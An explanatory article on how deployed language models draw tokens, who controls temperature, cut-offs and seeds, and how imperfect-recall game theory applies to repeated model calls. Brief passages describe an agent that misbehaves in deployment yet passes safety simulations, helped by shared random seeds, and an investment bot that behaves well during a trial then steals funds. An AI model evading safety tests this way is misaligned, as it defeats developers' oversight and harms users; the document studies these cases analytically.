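# Who controls a deployed language model's random choices, and who can predict them

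## How a model draws a token, and who controls each step

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a score for every token that could come next. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and a model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A separate piece of code, the sampler, turns the scores into probabilities and uses a random number to select one token. Each selection is called a draw. The server then adds the token to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

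This division of labour matters when a model ought to act unpredictably. A model that schedules inspections, bids in auctions or plays poker may do best by choosing at random with particular probabilities. It can do that only if the system around it supplies random numbers. People, rather than the model, decide where those numbers come from, whether they repeat and who else can know them.

### From scores to probabilities

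Take a model that must answer "left" or "right". Suppose each word is one token and every other token scores so low that its probability is negligible. The raw scores, or logits, are 0.693 for "left" and 0 for "right". The sampler divides each score $z_i$ by a setting $T$, the temperature, and applies the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to one. With $T = 1$ the two exponentials are 2 and 1, so "left" has probability 2/3 and "right" 1/3. Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing, so the probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores. Temperature divides that gap by $T$. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) points out that this is the same as raising each $T = 1$ probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. At $T = 0.5$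 the odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1.

Many systems also remove unlikely tokens before drawing. Aboulalaâ justifies this by noting that if implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3%, a 500-token answer will almost certainly contain at least one, and everything after it will build on the mistake. Top-k keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches $p$. With either method, the sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

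The order of these operations is a convention, but it can determine whether a choice is random at all. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models on servers, applies temperature before the cut-offs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for checking a provider's outputs that applies the cut-offs first. Suppose the example above uses $T = 0.5$ and a top-p of 0.75. If temperature comes first, "left" has probability 0.8, which already reaches 0.75, so "right" is dropped and the answer is always "left". If the cut-off comes first, "left" has probability only 0.667, so both words remain, and "right" is still chosen one time in five after temperature is applied.

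### Two ways to use a random number

The older method is inverse transform sampling. The sampler lists the tokens in some order and keeps a running total of their probabilities. It then draws a random number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and selects the first token at which the running total exceeds $u$. In the example (back at $T = 1$), the totals are 0.667 after "left" and 1 after "right". If $u$ is 0.80, only the second total exceeds it, so the model answers "right". Any $u$ below 0.667 gives "left", so "left" comes up two times in three.

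The second method, the Gumbel-max trick, gives every token its own random number. It turns each number $u_i$ into noise $g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$, which follows a bell-like but lopsided curve, the Gumbel distribution, and then selects

$$\arg\max_i \,(z_i + T g_i),$$

the token with the highest score after the noise. Suppose "left" receives the number 0.30 and "right" receives 0.80. The noise values are −0.186 and 1.500, the totals are 0.507 and 1.500, and the answer is again "right".

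Adding noise and taking the maximum reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly. The easiest proof uses an equivalent method, which vLLM uses and *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes. This method draws a waiting time $q_i$ for each token from the standard exponential distribution and selects the token with the largest $p_i/q_i$, which is also the one with the smallest $q_i/p_i$. Dividing $q_i$ by $p_i$ gives an exponential waiting time with rate $p_i$. The chance that a given token's waiting time is the shortest equals its share of the total rate. The rates here sum to one, so each token is selected with probability $p_i$, which is 2/3 for "left". Taking the logarithm of $p_i/q_i$ gives the Gumbel version.

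According to Karvonen and colleagues, most modern inference engines use Gumbel-max because it suits graphics processors better. It performs one operation per token and then takes the maximum, without sorting or keeping a running total.

The two methods give the same probabilities but can turn the same random numbers into different answers. If "left" had received 0.80 and "right" 0.30, Gumbel-max would have selected "left". Inverse transform sampling with $u = 0.80$ would also have selected "left" if the list had begun with "right". Predicting a draw therefore requires knowing both the random numbers and how the sampler uses them.

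### Where the randomness enters

Nothing in the network is random by design. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, write the process as two functions. The first maps the text so far to a probability distribution. The second maps that distribution and a noise value to a token. Fix the prompt and the whole sequence of noise values, and the entire output follows. *Gumbel Straight Flow* (2026) treats generation in the same way, as a deterministic map from an array of noise to a text. (Rounding errors on real hardware disturb the scores slightly, which nobody intends; a later section deals with them.)

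Corvelo Benz and colleagues used the separation to compare models. They gave each model the same noise, so that none got luckier draws than another. On standard benchmarks, they needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions about which model was more accurate.

Because computers are deterministic, samplers normally get their noise from a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short starting value, the seed, into a long stream of numbers that only look random. The same seed always gives the same stream. A seed can come from, for example, the time of execution, a value written into the source code, or another program (Beckers, 2025, *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*).

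The next draw depends on both the seed and the generator's position in its stream, which together make up the generator state. Suppose a seed gives a stream that begins 0.80, 0.35. Under inverse transform sampling, the first call in the example uses 0.80 and returns "right". If the generator continues from there, the second call uses 0.35 and returns "left". If the server instead restarts the generator from the same seed, the second call uses 0.80 and returns "right" again.

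Serving systems differ in whether the generator's state belongs to the request or to the server. In vLLM, a request that carries a seed gets its own generator, and Liu and Han found that its draws depend only on the seed, the step in the answer and the token's number in the vocabulary. They rebuilt the draws for seed 42 from outside and recovered 98% of the tokens two models had produced. *CoRun* (2026), a design for repeatable inference, also ties the generator state to the request, so other people's requests cannot advance it. SGLang, another open-source serving program, has a seeded sampler that computes its Gumbel noise with a hash function, which scrambles its input in a fixed way. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the same input and seed therefore always produce the same sample. Requests without their own seed usually draw on the server's generator, whose next number depends on how many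 the server has already used.

### Who sets each step, and who can see it

Four parties influence a draw. The developer trains the network. The operator deploys it in a product and chooses the settings. The inference provider runs it on hardware. The requester, who may be a user, a program or an opponent, sends the input. One company often fills several of these roles. For example, a laboratory that sells access to its own model is both developer and provider.

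| Step | Who can set it | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Developer, by training; operator and requester, by the text they supply | Provider; operator or requester if the interface returns probabilities |
| Temperature and cut-offs | Provider; operator or requester where the interface allows it | Provider, and whoever chose the values |
| Sampler code | Provider | Provider; anyone, if the code is public |
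| Seed and generator state | Provider; operator or requester where the interface accepts a seed | Provider; whoever supplied the seed knows that much |
| Chosen token | Nobody directly, unless a setting forces it | Provider, and whoever receives the output |

Deployments differ a lot in how much control they give requesters. Software like vLLM accepts a temperature, both cut-offs and a seed with every request. It also accepts a bias of up to 100 points on any token's score, or a list of the only tokens allowed. In the example, a bias of 100 on "right" makes that answer practically certain whatever the random number, so a requester with this control can dictate the choice. Requesters can also ask for the probabilities, but by default vLLM reports them as they were before temperature was applied. At $T = 0.5$, a requester would see 2/3 for "left" while the sampler was using 4/5.

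Commercial interfaces vary more in the controls they offer. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* shows a request to a Gemini model that sets temperature, both cut-offs and a seed. Anthropic has been withdrawing such controls. Its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that a request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k can fail with an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that it will ignore those three settings for Claude 5 Sonnet. Ignoring a setting is arguably worse than returning an error, because the requester may believe the setting took effect.

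The provider's control is the hardest for anyone else to check. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's inference service, outside the network itself, that systematically kept the sampler from selecting the most likely tokens. It went unnoticed for weeks, even though some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters back.

The table omits the model because the model normally has no access to these settings. Its only input is text, and the sampler applies the temperature and the random number after the network has computed its scores. An operator could write the temperature into the prompt but doesn't have to. A model that ought to answer "right" one time in three can at best produce scores that would have that effect at $T = 1$, and the operator's temperature may then turn one in three into one in five. The model does receive the outcome, since each chosen token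 joins the text for the next step, but a single token reveals little about the random number used to choose it. Beckers notes that the model also has no internal memory that keeps track of its computation. Unless someone puts an earlier answer into the prompt, the model has no record on a second call that it has already answered "right".

### Three tests of a useful random choice

Whether a draw is any use as a random choice depends on three properties, and a system can have one without the others.

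The first is spread, which means that more than one outcome must be possible. Greedy decoding (a temperature of zero) has no spread because it always takes the highest-scoring token. The top-p setting above that removed "right" before the draw has none either. Spread depends on the probabilities the sampler draws from, so there can be none even when the model's scores are well balanced.

Independence means that each call gets a separate draw, so knowing one answer doesn't help in guessing the next. Cohere, a company that sells access to language models, gives an example of failure in its guide *predictable outputs*. A program asks a model for a random word twice with the same seed and gets "onomatopoeia" both times. The dependence can be much harder to see when the prompts differ. Liu and Han gave a batch of different prompts one shared seed. In five models, between 6% and 9% of the answers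 opened with the same three words as another answer, compared with at most 0.3% when every request had its own seed. Each answer on its own was still a valid sample from the model's probabilities, so no test on a single request could have revealed the link.

The last property is secrecy, which means that an opponent cannot compute the outcome beforehand. An opponent who knows only the probabilities in the example should guess "left" every time and will be right two times in three. The draw is secret if the opponent can do no better than that. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility* page, the server-wide seed is 0 by default, which anyone can look up, while Modular, which makes a rival serving system, documents a default seed that is a cryptographically secure random value. An opponent who knows the seed still needs the position in the stream, the scores and the sampler's rule to compute the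 draw, but the seed was the only one of these meant to be unguessable.

Neither secrecy nor independence guarantees the other. If a server numbers its requests and uses those numbers as seeds, each call gets a separate draw, but anyone who knows the scheme and can run the model can work out every answer in advance. If the server instead restarts from the same secret seed on every call, an opponent can't predict the first answer, but can learn all the later ones by sending the same request.

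## Why repeated identical decisions need separate draws

Game theorists have studied forgetful decision makers since the 1950s. A player has perfect recall if, at every decision, they still know everything they knew and did earlier in the game, and imperfect recall otherwise. A language model that answers the same prompt twice, with no record of its first answer, has imperfect recall. The value of choosing randomly can then depend on whether the model uses one draw for both answers or a separate draw for each.

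### Calls that look the same to the model

Game theory describes forgetting with information sets, which are groups of situations that the decision maker cannot tell apart. Any plan has to treat all the situations in a set alike. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) concentrate on an extreme case they call absentmindedness, in which two situations in the same information set lie on the same path. The decision maker passes through one and later the other, and on reaching the second cannot tell whether the first has already happened.

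Calls to a hosted model easily produce this situation. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface to Claude is stateless by default, so a program has to send the full conversation with every request. (A beta option lets the service keep the conversation until five minutes after the last request.) If a program sends the same text twice, both calls use the same probabilities, so the model cannot reliably answer "continue" the first time and "exit" the second unless the prompts differ, for example by a request number.

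A decision maker can have imperfect recall without a failing memory. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that a driver may remember every intersection perfectly and still be unable to work out that the current one is the 17th. They also mention an older interpretation, from Isbell in 1957, in which the decision maker is an organisation. Its many agents share the same interests and act at different moments, but the organisation either must keep their instructions simple or cannot pass messages between them. A program that calls one model from many places resembles such an organisation.

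### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's driver is sitting in a bar, planning his trip home by highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he takes neither, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he cannot tell whether it is the first or the second, and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one.

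Without randomising, he has only two plans. Exiting earns 0 and continuing earns 1. He can't get home, because that takes a different action at each intersection.

Suppose instead that he continues with probability $q$ at each intersection and uses a separate draw each time. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, which has probability $q(1-q)$. He reaches the motel with probability $q^2$. His expected payoff is

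$$4q(1-q) + q^2 = 4q - 3q^2.$$

Tossing a fair coin at each intersection therefore earns 1.25. The slope of the curve, $4 - 6q$, is zero at $q = 2/3$, where the payoff reaches its maximum of 4/3.

Remembering the first intersection would work better still. A driver who moved a pebble from one pocket to the other there would get home every time, but Piccione and Rubinstein rule out such devices. In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) measure the loss from forgetting by dividing the payoff with perfect recall by the payoff without it. For the driver, that ratio is 4 divided by 4/3, or 3.

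The example became famous as a paradox because the driver seems to have a reason to drop his plan once he is on the road. With $q = 2/3$ he always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two times in three, so at any intersection he should assign probability 0.6 to being at the first. If he keeps that belief and chooses a new $q$ for the rest of the trip, the best value is 1/3. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations at the planning stage and on the road differ but do not conflict. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, attribute to Aumann the rule that a driver at an intersection controls only what he does there.

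To check the rule, suppose the driver will continue with probability 2/3 at any other intersection. Exiting now earns 4 if this is the second intersection, which has probability 0.4, so exiting is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 on average if this is the first intersection and 1 if it is the second, so it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Since the two are equal, he gains nothing by changing the plan. By the same reasoning, a model that works out its choice afresh on every call can stay with 2/3.

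### One random choice at the start, or one at each decision

A pure strategy fixes one action for each information set. A player using a mixed strategy chooses a pure strategy at random before play begins and then follows it. A player using a behavioural strategy makes a separate random choice each time they reach a decision point. Fox and colleagues describe this as the difference between picking a random seed once, before play begins, and picking a new one at every decision.

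Both occur in ordinary software. *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?* (Cristau, David and Horn, 2010) gives the example of a computer that generates a random network address once and then keeps it, which amounts to a mixed strategy. The paper contrasts this with the secure shell protocol, used for remote logins, which generates a new random session key every hour or every gigabyte of data.

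In 1953 Harold Kuhn proved that mixed and behavioural strategies are equivalent for a player with perfect recall. Every strategy of either kind has a counterpart of the other kind that gives each outcome the same probability, whatever the opponents do. To turn a behavioural strategy into a mixed one, the player makes one draw in advance for each information set and writes down the resulting plan. To go the other way, the player chooses at each decision with the probabilities that the mixed strategy implies, given their own actions so far.

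Both conversions fail for the driver. He has only one information set, so drawing in advance gives him one action, which he takes at both intersections. He can mix "always continue" with "always exit", but these plans earn 1 and 0, so no mixture of them can earn more than 1. The reverse conversion fails because a half-and-half mixture of the two plans never takes him home, while any behavioural strategy that gives some chance to each action sometimes does.

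Ordinary forgetfulness, where a player may forget what they did earlier but always knows which decision they are facing, causes fewer problems. Each behavioural strategy then has an equivalent mixed one, as Fox and colleagues explain, though some mixed strategies still have no behavioural equivalent. Isbell showed in 1957 that such a player, acting alone, never needs to randomise. Each path uses the probabilities for any one decision at most once, so the expected payoff is linear in each probability and is highest when that probability is 0 or 1. The driver uses the same probability twice, so his payoff contains $q^2$ and can peak somewhere between 0 and 1.

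Piccione and Rubinstein had to include separate draws in their definition of a behavioural strategy, which they treat as a random device that is "activated independently" at every visit to the information set. On a deployed model, the server has to make the draws independent.

### What reuse costs the driver

Let a language model do the driving. A program sends it the same prompt at each intersection, and the sampler returns "continue" if its random number is below 2/3 and "exit" otherwise. Suppose the generator's stream begins 0.35, 0.80. With separate draws the model continues, then exits, and the driver gets home. If the server restarts the generator before the second call, it uses 0.35 again and the driver ends up at the motel. Had the stream begun with 0.80, he would have left at the first exit. Getting home takes one number below 2/3 and one above it, so a shared draw can never do it.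 (A stored answer that the server returns a second time has the same effect.)

With a shared draw, the driver either passes both intersections, with probability $q$, or leaves at the first, so his expected payoff falls from $4q - 3q^2$ to $q$. The policy that was best with separate draws now earns 2/3 when averaged over possible seeds, which is half of what it earned before and less than the 1 he would get by always continuing. If the operator fixes one seed permanently, every trip ends in the same place, which is the disastrous area for one seed in three.

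Real systems may reuse a draw only some of the time. Let the reuse rate $r$ be the probability that the second call receives the first call's outcome instead of a fresh draw. The expected payoff is then

$$V(q, r) = rq + (1 - r)(4q - 3q^2).$$

This is a short extension of Piccione and Rubinstein's example, not a result from their paper. Setting the slope in $q$ to zero gives the best continuation probability for a known reuse rate,

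$$q^* = \frac{4 - 3r}{6(1 - r)},$$

as long as that is no more than 1.

| Reuse rate | Payoff if $q$ stays at 2/3 | Best $q$ | Payoff at the best $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| 1/4 | 1.167 | 0.722 | 1.174 |
| 1/2 | 1.000 | 0.833 | 1.042 |
| 2/3 | 0.889 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 1 | 1.000 |

With $q$ at 2/3, the payoff simplifies to $(4 - 2r)/3$, which equals 1 at $r = 1/2$. At that reuse rate the driver does no better than he would by always continuing, and at higher rates he does worse. Adjusting $q$ helps only a little. The best $q$ rises with the reuse rate and reaches 1 at $r = 2/3$, and from there on the best policy is always to continue.

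An operator who could measure the reuse rate might make that adjustment, but the model can't make it alone.

The motel also limits the loss. Cristau and colleagues describe a harsher version, the D.U.I. game, in which the player wins only by staying on the road once and then leaving it. A player who makes a separate fair draw for each decision wins a quarter of the time. A player with a mixed strategy always loses, because it repeats the same choice. With partial reuse, the chance of winning is therefore $(1 - r)/4$, and there is no safe plan.

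### When a shared draw is better

Sharing a draw is sometimes useful. Suppose two copies of a model must each choose left or right without communicating, while a guard guesses a side. The copies win only if they choose the same side and the guard guesses the other. The guard knows how the copies choose but cannot see the result of any draw. If the copies share one fair draw, they win half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if each makes a separate fair draw.

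If the copies share one fair draw, they always match and the guard guesses wrong half the time, so they win with probability 1/2. With separate fair draws, they match only half the time and the guard is wrong in half of those cases, so they win with probability 1/4. No other probabilities for the separate draws can guarantee them a higher chance of winning. Reusing a draw helps here, and the chance of winning with fair draws is $(1 + r)/4$.

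*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game with the same structure, a penalty shoot-out with a forgetful shooter. The shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before the kick, having forgotten the first choice, and fails if the two differ. With separate draws, the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching. For example, if the guard facing the copies guesses each side half the time, separate draws win 1/4 of the time, but the copies would win 1/2 of the time if both always went left. The guard would then always guess left and the copies would win nothing, so they should switch to the right, the guard should follow, and the cycle would never end. A mixed strategy that plays left twice or right twice with equal probability restores the equilibrium.

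Some tasks require reusing a draw for some decisions and making a new draw for others. Cristau and colleagues construct a game of repeated rounds in which the player moves left or right twice per round. If the opponent guesses the first move, a new round begins. Otherwise the player wins by repeating that move and loses for good by changing it. A player who makes one fair draw per round and uses it for both moves eventually wins with probability 1. A player who makes a separate draw for every move, or a single draw for the whole game, cannot guarantee a probability above 1/2. With a single draw, an opponent who always guessed left would block the player forever whenever the draw was left. An operator who switched reuse on or off for the whole game would therefore miss the best strategy with either setting.

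### Why AI agents forget

One remedy for the driver's problem is to give the model a memory, but this is impossible for many agents, and the operators of others don't want it.

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, observe that people commonly copy software, so an agent may well meet copies of itself and may not know which copy it is. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, add agents that run across many machines with different information, and agents that act in a simulation before they act in the real world. One of their examples is a recommendation system that runs on many phones and cannot contact its operator during the day. The operator wants to learn what people like and would learn very little by showing everyone the same content, so each phone should randomise. Tewolde and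 colleagues call this a mixed strategy, but it works only if each phone makes its own draw, because phones with the same seed would all choose the same content.

An agent can be made to forget on purpose to protect privacy. The same paper describes a driving assistant that takes over when a person makes a serious error. It has to reason about how well similar people drive, but it is not allowed to store information about the individual. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, argue that language models are well suited to deliberate forgetting, because an operator can divide private information among separate instances and discard an instance afterwards. A buyer's agent could then inspect a secret before paying for it, and forget it if the buyer declines. They propose running such agents inside secure hardware that lets outsiders verify the deletion.

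Forgetting can also make an agent easier to trust. Berker and colleagues imagine an investment bot that a customer first tests in a free trial. If the bot can tell when the trial is over, it has an incentive to behave well until then and steal the money afterwards. The customer foresees this and decides not to invest, so both end up worse off than if the bot could not tell the trial from real use.

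The most recent of these papers, *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), turns such cases into a benchmark and tests optimisation algorithms on 61 decision problems, many of them designed to involve absentmindedness. One family of problems resembles the game Battleship. The agent searches a grid for hidden targets and remembers its hits but forgets its misses, much as a medical system might have to delete what it learned about unsuitable blood donors. The agent needs a separate draw for each turn because it faces the same board after a miss as before. If the server reused the draw, the agent would pick the same empty square until it ran out of turns.

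Another family concerns safety tests, in which a developer runs an agent in simulation and deploys it only if it behaves well. The paper notes that an agent with a fixed chance of misbehaving becomes exponentially less likely to escape notice as the number of simulations grows. This also assumes separate draws. An agent that behaves well with probability 2/3 would pass five independent tests only 13% of the time. If all five runs share a draw, it passes 67% of the time, because the last four tests add no information.

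Tewolde and colleagues exclude mixed strategies from the benchmark, as they did in their 2024 paper, because these strategies let a player coordinate its actions across decisions. That coordination implies a form of memory, which does not fit a study of agents that forget. The restriction is sensible for the agent, but it does not cover the server. A restarted seed or a stored answer can link two calls even though the model has no memory of earlier calls. The benchmark's payoffs for absentminded agents therefore apply to a deployed model only if each call gets its own random draw.

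The driver's draws need to be independent, but they don't need to be secret, because nobody on the highway is trying to guess where he will turn. Even if a stranger read both random numbers before the driver left the bar, the driver's expected payoff would still be 4/3. The two copies do need secrecy, because a guard who could see their draw would beat them every time.

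## Temperature and seed settings

The absent-minded driver's best policy is to continue two times in three at each exit, with a separate draw each time. Even if a model's scores give exactly those odds, the operator's temperature, cut-off and penalty settings may change them afterwards. A seed doesn't change the odds, but it determines which calls share a draw.

### How temperature changes the odds

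At temperature $T$, odds of 2 to 1 become $2^{1/T}$ to 1. The table shows the effect on a driver whose model gives odds of 2 to 1 for "continue" over "exit".

| Temperature | Odds of continuing | Chance of continuing at each exit | Chance of getting home | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 to 1 | 0.586 | 0.243 | 1.314 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 1.333 |
| 0.5 | 4 to 1 | 0.800 | 0.160 | 1.280 |
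| 0.2 | 32 to 1 | 0.970 | 0.029 | 1.058 |
| 0 | always continues | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |

The payoff falls slowly because a driver who keeps going still reaches the motel. The chance of getting home falls much faster, from 22% to 3% at a temperature of 0.2. In the harsher D.U.I. game, which has no motel, that chance is the player's whole payoff.

A temperature above zero does not affect a fair coin flip if the model gives both sides exactly equal scores, because dividing them by the same number keeps them equal. If the model gives one side 51% and the other 49%, a temperature of 0.1 turns this into roughly 60% and 40%, and a temperature of zero picks the likelier side every time. At zero, even an exact tie usually gives the same side every time, because greedy decoding usually breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary.

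Someone who knew the temperature could correct for it in advance. For the final odds of "continue" to be 2 to 1, the model's odds before temperature is applied must be $2^T$ to 1, which means a 58.6% chance of "continue" at a temperature of 0.5 and 53.5% at 0.2. The correction has to be more precise as the temperature falls, and no correction is possible at zero.

All of this assumes that a single token determines the choice. Many current models write out their reasoning first, and the choice may then depend on many small chances along the way. Suppose a model chooses "exit" only if its reasoning takes an unlikely turn, and it has 40 opportunities to do so, each with a probability of 1%. It will exit 33% of the time, almost the same as before. At a temperature of 0.5, each 1% chance falls to about 0.01%, and the model exits only 0.4% of the time, compared with 20% when a single token determined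 the choice. So for a model that reasons first, nobody can work out the effect of a temperature from the intended odds alone, and they would have to run the model repeatedly and count how often it exits.

### Cut-offs and penalties

A cut-off can remove an option completely. With a top-p of 0.6, "continue" reaches the threshold on its own because its probability is 2/3. The sampler then drops "exit", and the driver always ends up at the motel. Any top-p up to 2/3 has this effect.

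Google Cloud illustrates top-p with three tokens that have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a top-p of 0.5, the model can select only the first two. The setting excludes the third token and all less likely tokens, although together they held half of the probability.

Settings that look harmless can combine badly. A top-p of 0.95, the value in Google Cloud's sample request, keeps both of the driver's options at a temperature of 1. At 0.2, "continue" has a probability of 0.97, so a sampler that applies temperature first will drop "exit". The same top-p would affect the model that reasons first even more. A token with a probability of 99% passes the threshold alone, so all 40 of the 1% turns would be removed and the model would never exit at any temperature up to 1.

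Penalties work differently, because they make one draw in a reply depend on the earlier ones. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* gives the formula. If a reply already contains token $j$ a total of $c_j$ times, the sampler subtracts

$$c_j \, \alpha_{\text{frequency}} + [c_j > 0] \, \alpha_{\text{presence}}$$

from its score, where the bracket is 1 if the token has appeared at all and 0 otherwise. OpenAI suggests values between about 0.1 and 1 to reduce repetition somewhat. Consider a model that lists a series of moves in one reply and intends "left" and "right" to have odds of 2 to 1 each time. With a frequency penalty of 0.693, a single "left" brings the next move to even odds, and three in a row make "right" the favourite by 4 to 1. Anyone who had seen the first three moves could then guess the fourth correctly 80% of the time.

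The model gets no information about these changes, and the probabilities a server reports may not reflect them either. A more reliable check is to send the deployed system the same prompt many times and count the answers. A hundred calls would usually distinguish a two-thirds chance from a four-fifths chance, since they should give about 67 "continues" in one case and 80 in the other. But the count is a good estimate of the probability only if each call gets its own random draw, which depends on the seed.

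### How far a seed reaches

Operators use seeds in four main ways, which differ in how many calls depend on one starting value.

| Scope of the seed | Same prompt sent again | Different prompt | What repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for the whole server | New numbers | New numbers | The entire sequence, if the server restarts and gets the same requests in the same order |
| One fixed value on every request | Same numbers | Same numbers | Every draw at a given position |
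| Computed from the prompt | Same numbers | Unrelated numbers | All draws for that prompt |
| Fresh for every call | New numbers | New numbers | Nothing |

A seed for the whole server suits the driver because the generator continues from one call to the next, so his second exit gets a new number. But the operator may run several copies of the server and start them all with the same seed. If the program sends the two calls to different copies that have both just started, the calls can get the same number.

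Using the same seed for every request is the worst case for him, because it makes the reuse rate 1. Operators have good reasons to do this, such as making bugs easier to reproduce, but they may not realise that it also removes the randomness from repeated decisions.

A seed computed from the prompt, for example with a hash function, causes the driver the same problem, since both exits produce the same prompt. The operator can fix this by adding a request number to the prompt, because each new number gives a new seed and therefore a separate draw. With a fixed seed, the request number doesn't change the random numbers, so the answer stays the same if the model ignores the number, as it should.

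Using a new seed for every call solves the problem as long as the seeds differ. If the seed comes from a clock that ticks once a second, all calls within the same second share it.

### One seed on different prompts

One seed can also link the answers to different prompts, as it did in Liu and Han's batches. In the model of text generation that Corvelo Benz and colleagues use, each position in a reply has its own independent noise value, so the second token gets a new value even under a fixed seed. But two replies with the same seed share the noise value at each position, which links them.

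Suppose a model decides which of 100 restaurants to inspect. It receives a separate prompt for each one and answers "yes" or "no" in a single token, with a one-third chance of "yes". If each answer is drawn independently, the model will choose about 33 restaurants, and rarely fewer than 24 or more than 43. If the operator uses the same seed for every request, all 100 decisions depend on the same random numbers. The model then chooses every restaurant or none, and for two seeds in three it chooses none.

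Suppose the model gives riskier restaurants a higher probability of "yes". Under a shared seed, the random numbers act as a single threshold, and the model selects for inspection exactly those restaurants whose probability is above it. A low-risk restaurant is therefore selected only if all the riskier ones are too. This follows from a property that Corvelo Benz and colleagues call counterfactual stability. Roughly, if some noise selects a token, the same noise would still select it if the model had given it a higher probability. The Gumbel-max method has this property, and they note that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, implements this method.

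The same link let them compare models with fewer samples. If two models' scores tend to rise and fall together, subtracting one from the other cancels part of the random variation, and the variance of the difference falls by twice their covariance. The inspector adds results instead of subtracting them, so the same covariance makes the total more variable, raising the standard deviation of the number of inspections from about 5 to 47.

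A shared seed doesn't change the average result of any single call, but it can change anything that depends on two calls together, and more data will not remove the effect. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues ranked more than two models by comparing their answers in pairs, shared and separate noise could produce different rankings even with unlimited samples.

Replies are less closely linked when their layouts differ. If one reply begins with "yes" and another with "My answer is yes", the decisions fall at different positions and use different noise. A model that reasons at length before answering will rarely decide at the same position for two different prompts, so its final answers should be much less closely linked. If the prompts are identical, however, the reasoning and the final answer both repeat.

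### The default seed in vLLM

Operators who run a model on their own machines either choose a seed or accept the default. According to vLLM's documentation, the older version of its core engine, V0, left the seed unset by default, so each run gave different results at any temperature above zero. The newer version, V1, uses a seed of 0 unless the operator supplies another, and the operator can't leave it unset.

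vLLM explains that several worker processes have to sample the same tokens in techniques such as speculative decoding, where a fast method proposes several tokens ahead and the main model checks them. If two workers drew different tokens, they would continue with different texts. A shared seed prevents this.

That is a good reason for the workers to share a seed, but instead of using 0, an operator could generate a random value at startup and give it to all of them.

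On a busy server, an outsider who knows that the seed is 0 must also work out the generator's position, which depends on the earlier requests and how the server grouped them. vLLM's developers once called it "almost impossible" to make this scheduling deterministic on a live server. They now offer a batch-invariant mode in which results don't depend on the scheduling, though only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM. The random choices are easiest for an outsider to predict just after a restart, or on a private server that handles nobody else's requests. If a request carries its own seed, other traffic doesn't make its random choices harder to predict.

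The default also affects experiments. According to vLLM, a seed of 0 keeps results consistent from one run to the next, even at temperatures above zero. A researcher who starts the same script five times to get five independent safety tests may therefore get the same results each time. Sending five requests within one run, or giving each run a different seed, avoids this.

vLLM's seed can also affect random choices that an operator makes outside the model, because it sets the generators in Python's standard library and in NumPy, a library for numerical work. Normally this happens in a separate process and does no harm. But one way to get repeatable results is to run vLLM in the same process as the operator's own code. If that code then simulates a coin toss with Python's `random` module, the result comes from a generator that vLLM has just seeded with 0.

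### What commercial services allow

Companies that sell access to their models have been removing customers' control over temperature. In 2025, Anthropic told developers moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set temperature or top-p but not both. The third-party *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026) reports that from Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, any value other than the default produced an error. LiteLLM, which makes software that routes requests to different providers, describes the same behaviour for temperature and top-p on Claude Fable 5.1. As of 4 December 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values return an error.

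Google announced a similar change in July 2026. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore all three settings, and future generations will return an error if a request includes them. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* confirms that this model ignores them too. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, and that model rejects the settings if Google kept to its plan.

The change can also affect programs whose code has stayed the same. Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash on 8 October, and according to Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash*, requests for it now go automatically to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A program that requests the old model at a temperature of zero gets no error, but the setting no longer has any effect, so decisions that used to be the same every time may start to vary.

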